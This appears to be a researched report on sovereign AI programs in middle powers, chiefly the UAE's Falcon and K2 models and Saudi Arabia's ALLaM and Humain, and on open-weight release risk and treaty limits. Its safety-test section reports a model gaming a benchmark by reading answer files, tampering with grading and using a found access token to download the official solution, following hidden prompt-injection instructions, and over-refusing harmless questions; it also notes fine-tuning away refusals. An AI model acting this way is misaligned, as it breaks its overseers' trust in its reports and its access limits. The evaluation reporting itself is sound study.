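# Sovereign AI programs in middle powers and the release of open-weight models

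## What sovereign AI programs are and why their released weights matter

A sovereign AI program is a government-backed effort to gain national control over AI chips, models or data. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the strongest AI models, and since 2023 dozens of other governments have begun paying for their own models, data centres and datasets. Anyone can download most of the language models these programs produce. As of January 2026, 37 of the 50 model projects counted in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) had released their weights, and six more had promised to.

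A middle power here is any state other than the United States and China with the means to support its own AI development. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists the European Union and sixteen states, including Canada, France, Indonesia and Vietnam.

Some researchers who fear catastrophe from very capable AI want states to agree on limits to its development. Any such agreement has to account for sovereign AI programs, because a government could train a forbidden model and then release its weights.

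### What a developer gives away with the weights

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts its training text well. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model and alter it without asking the developer. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but training the model is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

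With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer also publishes data and code. A fully open model comes with its weights, its training data or a recipe for assembling them, its code and its training records. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, under a licence that restricts their use. Apertus, a Swiss model built with public money, is fully open. Newspapers tend to call both kinds "open source", although outsiders can retrace how a model was made only if it is fully open. The weights alone let them use and modify the model, which is enough for misuse.

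A developer that hosts its model can watch how people use it, limit or cut off a customer, repair a faulty safeguard, or withdraw the model altogether. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can delete the file, which stops casual users but doesn't affect copies on private disks or other sites. A company can still release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can reverse a release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk.

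People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but a short round of further training on chosen examples, known as fine-tuning, can remove the refusals. Even well-meant fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken them. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and skill to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the danger among well-resourced actors. Stored at one byte per weight, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters fills 2.8 terabytes, or the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips, while a model of 70 billion parameters fits on one. A hobbyist couldn't afford twenty chips, but a criminal enterprise could easily afford to rent them.

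But open weights also have benefits that matter a good deal to small countries. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records abroad, and a university can adapt it to a language that no American company supports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that such benefits may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous. Most sovereign models today are probably in that category.

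### Three kinds of state backing

The best count of these programs comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* defines them as programs with material public investment and an explicit tie to national strategic interests. To meet the criteria in its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a project needs a documented instrument, such as a grant agreement or contract, and an actual contribution. The minimum contribution is $250,000 for a model or dataset where the budget is public, and $2 million for infrastructure. CNAS set these thresholds low so that the index would also include poor countries.

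Within that definition the state can stand in very different relations to the people doing the training.

A state can own the company or laboratory that builds the models, as Saudi Arabia owns Humain through its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. It can also subsidise a private company. SK Telecom, a South Korean operator, led the consortium that built A.X K1 with grants from the science ministry, but it bought the Nvidia chips itself. It published the model's weights under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. The European Union instead funds OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of public and private bodies that builds models for European languages.

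Whether a government owns a developer, subsidises it or works through a consortium matters most when the government wants to stop a release. An owner can forbid it. A government that only subsidises a company can attach conditions to the next grant, but a company with its own chips may decide to do without the grant. In a consortium, a funding agreement usually sets the terms of publication, and several institutions would have to reopen it. Signing a treaty would therefore bind some of these developers at once, while binding others would first require a domestic law.

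### How many there are, and how strong

*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) counts 184 sovereign AI projects across 67 countries and the European Union by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Two-fifths of the countries back just one project, and ten countries account for nearly 40% of the total. Disclosed investment is more concentrated, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounting for almost two-thirds. Infrastructure makes up 59% of the projects, models 32% and data 9%.

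Some developers further train an existing model, called a base model. Others build a from-scratch model, which starts from random weights. From-scratch projects are a sizeable and growing minority, making up about 40% of model projects in the August 2026 analysis and 21 of roughly 63, or about a third, on the index's own page. Among projects that disclose a base model, Llama is the most common choice.

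All of the from-scratch models lag far behind the frontier, the capability of the strongest models at a given date. About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Parameter counts are a crude guide to capability, partly because many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small share of the parameters, called the active parameters, work on each token (a word or piece of a word). A.X K1, for example, has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active. A weak model can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model did this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

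### Why governments build, and the suspension of June 2026

If the models are weaker than what a ministry could rent from California, governments must have other reasons for building them. In the strategies it reviewed, Chatham House finds national security, economic growth, better public services, geopolitical leverage and national values, and it concludes that only the United States and China aim to dominate the frontier. American law can compel a US company to hand over data that it stores abroad, which worries even allies. South Koreans objected when OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed territory, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) connects this episode to the demand for Korean models. The paper also separates four meanings of sovereignty: control over what crosses the border, effective authority at home, exclusion of outside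 powers, and recognition by other states, which is close to prestige.

Countries also fear being cut off, which CNAS gives as the reason more of them now train models from scratch. Until the summer of 2026, a cutoff was mostly hypothetical.

On June 9, 2026, the American company Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model: Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government sent the company an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Kahn (2026)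 identified the Commerce Department as the agency behind the order in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

The government imposed the controls after Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied but objected. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company had a stake in saying so, though it named the models it had tested. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of US organisations, while foreign partners waited. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

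Anthropic's Mythos model was unavailable for only nineteen days, but European politicians took the shutdown as proof of a larger problem. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, argued that others can unplug whatever infrastructure they control, and that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Singapore. The shutdown set a precedent for what had previously been only a warning, but it cannot explain the boom in sovereign programs, since the busiest half-year for new ones was the second half of 2025.

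A national model is only a partial remedy. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists other ways the United States can apply pressure, including chip licences and rules that reach foreign-made equipment containing US technology, and Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. But once a model's weights are on a domestic server, the model keeps working whatever Washington decides, whether it was trained at home or downloaded, like Llama. The original developer cannot control a downloaded copy, which is also why releasing weights is risky. Downloaders cannot count on getting the next version, however. Chavez observes that Meta and Alibaba, whose Qwen models are another common base, have both signalled a more closed approach.

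### One release is enough

Suppose ten developers can each train a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in common server software. Nine keep their models on their own servers and monitor how customers use them. The tenth, a state-backed laboratory in a middle power, publishes its model's weights. Within days, people in dozens of countries have copies, and someone has removed the model's refusals and posted the altered version. A criminal group now has the capability, just as it would if all ten had published. The other nine developers' restraint delayed this until the tenth's release, but provides very little protection afterward.

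Withholding weights is a weakest-link problem, because the public gets a capability if even one developer that has it releases its model. The chance that every developer withholds falls as the number of developers grows. If each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance of releasing in a given year, the chance that none does is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With twenty developers, it is 36%. Real governments watch one another, so their choices are not independent, but a release still becomes more likely as developers are added.

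The argument holds only if the tenth developer is capable. Publishing a model weaker than those already online adds little risk, which is why analysts speak of the marginal risk of a release, the increase over what existing models and other technologies already allow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. Chinese companies have been especially important suppliers of open-weight models, so the weakest link is currently in China. A middle power would become the weakest link only if it kept releasing models while the United States and China both held back.

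Withheld weights can also be stolen, although the same report identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Some researchers doubt that closing access helps. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restrictions alone push users towards less visible and less governable systems, and that weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges, so governance should focus on hardware. This is a fair objection to a ban without supporting measures. But it accepts the weakest-link argument's premise that nobody can control a released file, and if anything it strengthens the case for acting before a model exists.

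### What states could agree to limit

A restraint agreement is an international agreement that limits training, capability or the release of weights. The three possible limits work quite differently.

A cap on training compute forbids training a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Caps are attractive because large training runs need many chips, which inspectors can in principle find and count.

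A ceiling on capability forbids models that can do certain things, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon, even if they took little computing to train. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours agreements that define such capabilities of concern. This approach addresses the danger directly, but it relies on tests whose results do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world.

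A ban on releasing weights above a threshold lets states train and use strong models as long as they keep the weights private. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes a version in which only the most capable of three tiers stays closed. Of the three limits, a release ban restricts sovereign programs the least, because a ministry can run an unpublished national model just as independently as a published one. Its breaches are the hardest to remedy, though, since inspectors can halt an illegal training run if they catch it, whereas an illegal release is complete by the time anyone notices.

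Under any of the three, the concern is a holdout, meaning a state that can do what the agreement forbids and either stays outside it or joins without complying. Political speeches tend to obscure whether a state has that ability. A government that refuses to sign but cannot train a model above the threshold does the agreement little harm until it acquires the means.

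## The United Arab Emirates: Falcon, K2 and G42

Three organisations do most of the United Arab Emirates' work on large AI models. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes the Falcon models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes the K2 models through its Institute of Foundation Models (IFM). G42, a technology company, supplies capital and builds data centres.

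TII and MBZUAI, which reporters often treat as one program, have moved in opposite directions. In 2023 TII published some of the largest open-weight models in the world, and it now specialises in small Arabic ones. MBZUAI was still adapting a Chinese model in September 2025. A year later it released a 375-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch.

### Who owns and directs them

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) describes itself as part of the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council. Faisal Al Bannai, the council's secretary general, also advises the UAE's president on strategic research, and Najwa Aaraj is TII's chief executive, according to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026).

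MBZUAI is a public university that Abu Dhabi set up in 2019 and named after its current ruler, who is also the UAE's president. Eric Xing, the university's president, founded IFM in May 2025. IFM has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, and its newest family of models is K2 Horizon (MBZUAI, 2026).

G42 has both state and private shareholders, including Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and the country's national security adviser, chairs the company, and Peng Xiao is its chief executive. G42 and Mubadala founded MGX, a state-backed fund that invests in AI.

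The three overlap. G42 helped the university release K2 Think in 2025, and *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) names MBZUAI and the Abu Dhabi company Inception42 as the developers of Jais 3, an Arabic system announced in October 2026. All three also answer to a small circle around the president, so the UAE could probably enforce a limit on releases at home with a few instructions.

### What they have released

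| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters | Starting point | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Falcon 40B | TII | 40 billion | From scratch | Royalty licence, then Apache 2.0 |
| September 2023 | Falcon 180B | TII | 180 billion | From scratch | Apache 2.0 text with added limits |
| May 2025 | Falcon-H1 | TII | 0.5 to 34 billion | From scratch | TII Falcon licence |
| September 2025 | K2 Think | MBZUAI and G42 | 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 | Apache 2.0 |
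| December 2025 | K2-V2 | IFM | 70 billion | From scratch | Apache 2.0 |
| September 2026 | K2 Horizon | IFM | 0.9 to 375 billion | From scratch | Apache 2.0 |
| October 2026 | Falcon-Emirati | TII | 7 billion | Falcon-H1-Arabic | On TII's chat site |

TII first released Falcon 40B under a licence that required businesses to pay a 10% royalty once they earned more than $1 million from the model. Within weeks it dropped the royalty and switched to Apache 2.0. Falcon 180B followed in September 2023. TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's cloud. It released this larger model under stricter terms, which included an acceptable-use policy and required anyone selling hosted access to the model to get TII's permission first.

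In 2023 TII advertised Falcon's first place among open models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, but by April 2025 no Falcon model ranked in the top 500, according to Gulf News' *UAE's Falcon Arabic AI model to outcompete Middle East rivals*. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek had overtaken it. In May 2025 TII released Falcon-H1 in six versions, the largest with 34 billion parameters. Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi's TII Launches Arabic Version of Its Falcon LLM* reports that all Falcon models were then available on Hugging Face under TII's own licence. Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, gives TII's count of more than 55 million downloads, though downloads are a better measure of interest than of use.

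Since then TII has concentrated on small models and on Arabic. In January 2026 it published three Arabic versions of Falcon-H1. TII's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) calls them its most advanced Arabic family yet. Another release, Falcon H1R 7B, is a reasoning model that uses its own confidence scores to discard weak lines of reasoning as it works. Hakim Hacid, TII's chief AI researcher, said in TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* that it had deliberately put efficiency ahead of scale.

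Falcon-Emirati, which TII announced in October 2026, is narrower still. It has seven billion parameters and handles the Emirati dialect, including its idioms, poetry and cultural references. TII built it by further training Falcon-H1-Arabic on Emirati texts, Standard Arabic writing about Emirati heritage, and synthetic data. It scored 84.83% on Alyah, a test of the dialect, ahead of every open Arabic or multilingual model that TII evaluated. TII launched a speech-recognition model and a model for reading Arabic documents alongside it. According to the announcement in Al Bayan, Falcon-Emirati is available through TII's chat site. The announcement mentions no download, although TII had posted earlier Falcons on Hugging Face.

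Al Bannai said that having such capabilities inside the country lets it set its own priorities. A seven-billion-parameter dialect model serves that purpose. It is also far below any threshold a restraint agreement would plausibly set, so TII could continue its present work under almost any treaty.

The first K2, which is unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, was a 65-billion-parameter model released in 2024 by LLM360, a research group that included MBZUAI. MBZUAI and G42 presented the next model, K2 Think, as an Emirati reasoning model, but its developers had built it by further training Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. IFM then trained K2-V2 from scratch and used it in place of Qwen as the base for K2 Think V2. By early 2026 the K2 line no longer needed a foreign base model, though it still relied on foreign models in other ways.

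### How IFM built K2 Horizon

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents all six models in IFM's K2 Horizon family. The smallest, with 0.9 billion parameters, suits phones and watches. The flagship is a mixture-of-experts model with a nominal 375 billion parameters, about 23.6 billion of them active. Most of its layers contain 192 small sub-networks, called experts. The model selects eight of them for each token and also uses one that is always on.

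IFM trained the models on servers that each hold eight Nvidia H200 chips. It trained the flagship from scratch on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific papers and multilingual text. Much of the family's training data, about 10 trillion tokens, was synthetic text written or rewritten by other models. A second stage, on 1.9 trillion tokens, trained the flagship to handle documents of up to half a million tokens and introduced examples of software agents at work.

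Training at this scale often goes wrong, and IFM published a record of its problems. The loss, a measure of prediction error, sometimes jumped within a few steps, and a monitoring program then restarted the run from a recent checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. At one point the loss rose from about 0.9 to about 18, and it jumped again on most of the replays. Later, the run restarted more than forty times from one checkpoint before engineers got past the problem by going back to an earlier one. They made forty such rollbacks during pre-training. Companies rarely publish these details, which would be useful to another laboratory attempting its first large run.

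IFM then used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training favours the successful ones. It trained five specialist copies this way, for search, office work, tool use, science and following instructions, and merged their weights into one model. Finally, IFM trained the merged model on worked examples that it had generated mainly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models.

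On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test in which a model completes tasks at a computer's command line, the flagship passed 37.8% of attempts before reinforcement learning, 46.1% after it and 70.2% after the worked examples. About three-quarters of the gain came in this last round, which relied on Chinese models, though part of it was only practice with the test's response format. IFM still trained K2 Horizon from scratch, but building it would have been harder if Chinese companies had stopped publishing their weights.

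The model is competitive with other open-weight models, although GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, beats it on most of the tests IFM reports. The UAE model's clearest weakness is advanced science. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, it scored 8.6% against 20.9% for GLM-5.2.

### What IFM promised in September and published by November

On 3 September 2026 MBZUAI announced that it was releasing every K2 Horizon model with its weights, code, training data and methodology. But in the flagship's first days, its download page, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, offered only the finished model, and IFM promised there to release the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code later.

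By November IFM had delivered most of it. The technical report links to 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. Everything is under the Apache 2.0 licence except one collection of web text, which is under a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution. For the later training stages, IFM published the programs that generate the data rather than the data itself, so outsiders can produce similar but not identical data. K2 Horizon still meets the definition of a fully open model, and MBZUAI calls it the largest such release in history.

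Openness of this kind would give other developers a way around a release ban that covered only weights. If an agreement had forbidden IFM to publish the flagship's weights but not its data, code and logs, another developer could have trained its own version. A rough calculation from the model's active parameters and token count puts the training compute at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than TII used for Falcon 180B in 2023. A thousand H200 chips running at a third of their top speed would take about three months. Many companies and universities could rent that much computing power.

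### What the safety tests found

IFM tested K2 Horizon both as a chatbot and as an agent that can use tools. For the chatbot tests, it gave each model 88 sets of questions, totaling 16,458 prompts, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra grade the answers. The flagship averaged 0.976 out of 1 on refusing plainly harmful requests, but only 0.76 on requests for help with cyberattacks. It also wrongly declined about half of the harmless questions designed to look suspicious. Its overall average of 0.901 matched K2-V2's, but K2 Horizon is easier to trick and less prone to needless refusals.

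Four of the test sets concern the UAE. One contains harmful requests about Emirati government bodies, members of the royal family, charities and infrastructure. K2 Horizon refused 99.5% of them, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each refused 96%. Another contains leading questions on contested Emirati subjects, which IFM wanted the model to answer in a balanced way. K2 Horizon declined 12% of those questions and gave a fully neutral answer to 71%. These tests illustrate what governments mean by a model that reflects national values, because an Emirati institution decided what counts as harm to the royal family and as balance on a disputed question, just as an American company would for its own product.

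The results of the agent tests were much worse. IFM gave the model 311 tasks, 254 of them malicious, in isolated computer environments and counted a failure when it gave usable help towards the harmful goal. K2 Horizon avoided giving such help in 58.3% of the malicious tasks and failed in about 106. DeepSeek-V4-Flash avoided it in 58.7%, Kimi K3 in 65.4%, and GLM-5.2, the safest, in 71.6%.

In forty of the tasks, the user asked for something harmless, but a web page or file the model read contained hidden malicious instructions. K2 Horizon fully refused to follow them in one case and made substantial progress towards the attacker's goal in twenty-five. It refused 30% of direct requests for malicious work on files, compared with 85% for GLM-5.2. The K2 Team's explanation is that the model recognises the vocabulary of an attack but often misses the same attack when it takes the form of ordinary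 commands.

A separate audit looked for reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. IFM had GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, review the 500 passing attempts behind the flagship's Terminal-Bench score. It flagged 24, and counting those as failures would lower the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%. In eight of them the model had read expected answers left in the setup files, and in two it had tampered with the grading. In one case the model accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, found a GitHub access token on the machine, and used its internet access to locate and download the test's official solution. That case is a reason to be cautious about giving the model a machine with live credentials.

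Apparently, none of these results could have stopped the release. Neither the safety chapter nor the audit gives a score below which IFM would have withheld the weights, and IFM describes the safety check as the last step of development, after the work on fast inference. The K2 Team concludes that the agent results support only restricted use, with a person approving consequential actions and limits on the model's access to files and code. This is sensible advice for a company installing the model, but the weights had already been public for about two months when the technical report came out.

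The tests also do not cover the dangers that worry treaty advocates most. IFM did not examine whether K2 Horizon helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or whether it deceives its users. IFM warns that the scores are probably optimistic because it used fixed prompts, with no attacker who adapts to the model's answers. TII and G42 both signed the safety commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, but MBZUAI, which now publishes the country's strongest models, did not.

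The release can reasonably be defended on the grounds that its marginal risk was probably small, because Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 were already available for download and K2 Horizon is no more capable than the best of them. I think this argument is weaker for the checkpoints, the copies of the model that IFM published from every stage of training. Someone who wants a model with weak refusals may be able to start from a checkpoint saved before the final rounds of training and skip the work of removing refusals.

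### Chips, licences and Stargate UAE

Almost all the hardware behind these projects is American, and since 2023 exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes G42 as the UAE's national AI champion and the leader of a consortium with American partners. On the campus, G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

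The Commerce Department authorised the chip purchases in November 2025, after the ceremony. In a single announcement, it allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements under the department's supervision, meant chiefly to keep the chips and their computing power away from China.

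Eight months later, Washington removed most of this control for the UAE. A rule announced on 10 July 2026 lets the Emirati government and approved companies import advanced chips without a licence (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies operating in the country, such as Amazon and xAI. According to Ata's *Major US boost for UAE*, the UAE became the first Arab state in A:5, the export category the United States reserves for its most trusted partners. The rule covers only the UAE, so Humain does not benefit.

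The Commerce Department justified the change partly by citing the UAE's help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. Critics saw other motives in the rule, which also promises favourable review of chip applications involving MGX. MGX had used a digital currency from a Trump family-affiliated company to make a $2 billion investment. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about it. The United States can still cut off the UAE, but doing so is now harder because it would have to rewrite a published rule, whereas before it could leave an application unanswered.

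The war improved the UAE's access to chips but also made its data centres a target. Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026) reports that the UAE began to replace its single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites after Iran named the campus as a target. Six people familiar with the matter had described the revision to Reuters, whose account appears in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). As of late October, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still due to start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, 200 megawatts is enough for about 100,000 GB300s.

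Emirati model developers will not get all of that, and neither government appears to have published the share they may use. The closest figure is from a draft agreement, reported by Reuters in May 2025, that would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. G42 also has paying customers to serve, and Peng Xiao has presented AI services as a future Emirati export. Freifeld does not name TII or MBZUAI among the approved companies, but as public institutions they may qualify under the government exemption. They can also rent chips abroad, as TII did for Falcon 180B.

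A GB300 does about two and a half times as much training work as an H200. If G42 lent IFM even a tenth of the 35,000 chips authorised in 2025, IFM could do around nine times the computing that went into K2 Horizon's flagship in three months of training. IFM would still need the data, engineers and money for a run of that size, but not another American licence.

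## Saudi Arabia: ALLaM and Humain

Humain received the same American authorisation as G42 in November 2025, for the same number of chips, but has published far less. Anyone can download one version of ALLaM, the Saudi state's Arabic language model, which has seven billion parameters and dates from February 2025. A Chinese company built the most powerful Arabic model that Humain offers.

### From a state authority to a state company

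The Saudi government created the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) by royal order in August 2019. A year later, a national strategy set targets of about $20 billion in investment and a place among the world's top fifteen AI countries. SDAIA's research arm, the National Center for AI, built ALLaM. In *ALLaM*, Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024) explain that the leading models learn mostly from English, which they feared would slowly erode regional identities. They also worried about the cost of training, so they began with another developer's weights.

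The Public Investment Fund launched Humain on 12 May 2025, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman and Tareq Amin as chief executive. Humain took over ALLaM as a commercial product, and Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, announced a minority stake that October, according to LM Market Cap's *HUMAIN's ALLaM* (2026). The OECD puts the fund's allocation to AI ventures, including Humain, at more than $40 billion.

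### Which versions began as Llama

SDAIA's paper describes four models. Three, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, started from Meta's Llama 2. The fourth, also with 7 billion parameters, started from random weights.

Llama 2 was a poor starting point for Arabic. Its vocabulary contained so few Arabic tokens that it often broke words into single letters, which slowed training and increased the computation needed for each answer. SDAIA built an Arabic vocabulary and merged it into Llama's. To set each new token's starting values in the model, the team split the token into pieces already in Llama's vocabulary and averaged their values. The model learned much faster this way than from random values.

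Further training used a mixture of 45% Arabic and 55% English, which the team chose after trying six ratios. The English was included to preserve what the model had already learned. Because Arabic text was scarce, SDAIA supplemented about 270 billion tokens of original Arabic with another 270 billion machine-translated from English. It trained the two smaller Llama-based models on 1.2 trillion tokens of the mixture, repeating some of the data, and the largest on 600 billion.

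The from-scratch model trained first on 4 trillion tokens of English, then on 1.2 trillion tokens of mixed Arabic and English. In trials with one-billion-parameter models, training on both languages from the start had sometimes weakened the models' English or slowed progress in both.

| Model | Parameters | Starting point | Tokens added in training | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 7 billion | Llama 2 | 1.2 trillion | No public access found |
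| ALLaM-1 13B | 13 billion | Llama 2 | 1 trillion (the paper gives 1.2 trillion) | IBM's cloud |
| ALLaM 70B | 70 billion | Llama 2 | 600 billion | No public access found |
| ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview | 7 billion | From scratch | 5.2 trillion | Download |
| ALLaM-2 7B | 7 billion | From scratch | 5.2 trillion | Microsoft's cloud |
| ALLaM 34B | 34 billion | Unclear | Unclear | Humain's own services |
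| humain-m3 | 428 billion | MiniMax-M3 | More than 1 trillion | Preview on Humain's platform |

According to SDAIA's *ALLaM-2-7b-instruct*, ALLaM-1 models were further trained from existing open models, while ALLaM-2 models were trained from scratch. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* lists ALLaM among the projects built on Llama, which is true of ALLaM-1 but not of ALLaM-2, the version people can download.

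Some descriptions also overstate how much of the training data was Saudi. According to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), ALLaM was trained on more than 3 trillion tokens, which SDAIA compiled with help from over 400 experts and 160 government organisations. But SDAIA's *ALLaM-1-13b-instruct model card* breaks 3 trillion tokens into two parts: 2 trillion that Meta had used to train Llama 2, and 1 trillion from further training. If the 2025 figure comes from that total, Meta supplied two-thirds of the data.

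These were small training runs. The from-scratch model took about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. That is less than a tenth of what IFM used for K2 Horizon's flagship. All four models in the paper together took about a quarter as much compute as the flagship. SDAIA had between 128 and 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips available.

### What people can download

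SDAIA posted the from-scratch preview on Hugging Face in February 2025, and an identical copy is now under Humain's account. Its licence is unclear. LM Market Cap describes it as a research licence, which would normally exclude commercial use. *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview-reasoning-GGUF*, mradermacher's compressed copy of a modified version, has the more permissive Apache 2.0 tag. A tag on someone else's copy is weak evidence of SDAIA's terms, so a business would need to check the licence file that accompanies the original.

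The preview is open-weight but not fully open. When SDAIA's researchers published their paper, they were still auditing the training data and could not say whether they would ever share it.

The preview is good at Arabic for its size. Humain's *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview* reports that it averaged 64.4 on SDAIA's own Arabic tests, compared with 60.6 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and 71.3 for the 14-billion-parameter version. It did best on multiple-choice questions from the Saudi school curriculum, answering 91.8% correctly. That was more than a Qwen model ten times its size and about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o. In English it scored 46.9, well behind the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's 54.7. It can handle only 4,096 tokens, or a few pages of text. A Saudi education ministry might reasonably want such a model, and it posed little danger even in early 2025.

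Customers use the stronger ALLaM models through hosted services. IBM hosts the 13-billion-parameter model for about $1.80 per million tokens. IBM's *ALLaM 1 License* incorporates Meta's Llama 2 terms, so Saudi Arabia lacks full legal control over the first generation. Humain introduced the 34-billion-parameter model in August 2025 to run Humain Chat, its consumer chatbot. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite* reports that Humain chose not to launch it as a stand-alone model. Saudi Gazette reports that the model also powers Arabic support in a regional version of Replit, a coding tool, on Humain's cloud.

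### The model Humain ordered from China

Humain made its main statement about open weights on 3 September 2026, when it announced humain-m3 at the LEAP technology conference in Riyadh. It had commissioned the model from the Chinese company MiniMax, which it named as the developer in the headline of its press release (Humain, 2026). MiniMax further trained its own MiniMax-M3, released in June, on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic. Humain reports that humain-m3 had the highest average score on seven public Arabic tests among the frontier models it compared.

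Most of the training compute went into the base model. MiniMax-M3 has about 428 billion parameters, roughly 23 billion of them active, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax-M3*. By the same rule of thumb, training it on another trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. SDAIA had used more than that to train its seven-billion-parameter model two years earlier.

GDN Online, which carried Humain's announcement, reports that Humain planned to release the weights in October, once safety training was complete. Humain does not seem to have announced the release by early December, though it could have uploaded the weights without publicity. Until the weights are released, developers can use the model only as a research preview on Humain Node, the company's platform for renting access to models.

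Humain intends to use the MiniMax Community License for humain-m3. For MiniMax-M3, the license allows free commercial use only by individuals and companies with less than $20 million in annual revenue, according to PulseAugur's *MiniMax AI releases open-weight multimodal M3 model*. If humain-m3 carries the same terms, a large Saudi bank might need permission from MiniMax in Shanghai to use the kingdom's own Arabic model commercially. Still, once Humain has the weights on its own servers, MiniMax cannot switch the model off.

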